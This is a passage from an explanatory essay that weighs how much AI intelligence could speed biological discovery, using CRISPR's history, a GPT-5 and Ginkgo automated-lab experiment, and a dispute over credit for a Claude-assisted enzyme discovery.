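For this reason Amodei expects most from new tools and techniques. He estimates that biologists make about one major discovery of this kind a year, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the progress in biology. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make them ten times as often or more, partly because the same few people keep making them, which suggests skill more than luck. The projects were also often small and poorly funded, so money can't have been what mattered most.

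These answers to the sceptics' point about luck are reasonable but not conclusive. A scientist who makes one important discovery usually gets a better laboratory and better students, which would help with the next discovery even if the first was lucky.

He also argues that people could have made many of the discoveries years earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. If the necessary facts were available all that time, more intelligence would have saved most of those years.

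But not all of the facts were available in 1987, when biologists had seen only some strange repeated sequences in bacterial DNA. In 2005 they noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses. In 2007 experiments with bacteria used for making yoghurt confirmed that these stretches protect against infection, and in 2012 researchers showed in a test tube that they could direct one of the system's proteins to cut DNA wherever they chose. Noticing the match with viruses mostly required comparing sequences in databases, so a cleverer or more attentive reader might well have done it sooner. The experiments of 2007 and 2012 would still have taken time, although a good theory might have led someone to do them earlier. It is hard to say how much of the 25 years was due to slow thinking and how much to the need for experiments.

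### When the model chooses the experiments

If thinking and experimenting both take time, an AI might speed up the cycle by choosing the experiments as well as interpreting them. In 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a project in which GPT-5 chose mixtures of ingredients for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each one produced, and GPT-5 used the results to choose the next batch. The companies reported that this led to a cheaper way of making the protein.

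The model exchanged text and numbers with the laboratory, which did not seem to hold it back, since recipes and yields are short. The delay came from the chemistry and the machines, and the project dealt with it by running many tests at once, as was done in the two-week search for a melting point. This works when tests are small and cheap, but nobody could run a thousand colliders at once.

The project also suited the laboratory unusually well. The machines could already mix the ingredients and measure the one quantity that mattered, and each test showed how much better or worse a mixture was than the last. The novices who tried to learn laboratory work from language models had no such machines, and the models' advice made much less difference to them.

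In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude had helped to discover a new system of enzymes, which are proteins that speed up chemical reactions. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true. A model might notice something important in findings that its users had not fully understood, and that would be a contribution of intelligence. But if the group is right, the model didn't have to wait for experiments because other people had already spent four years doing them. Judging how much intelligence added would require knowing what the group had told Claude and what Claude proposed that the group had not already thought of.
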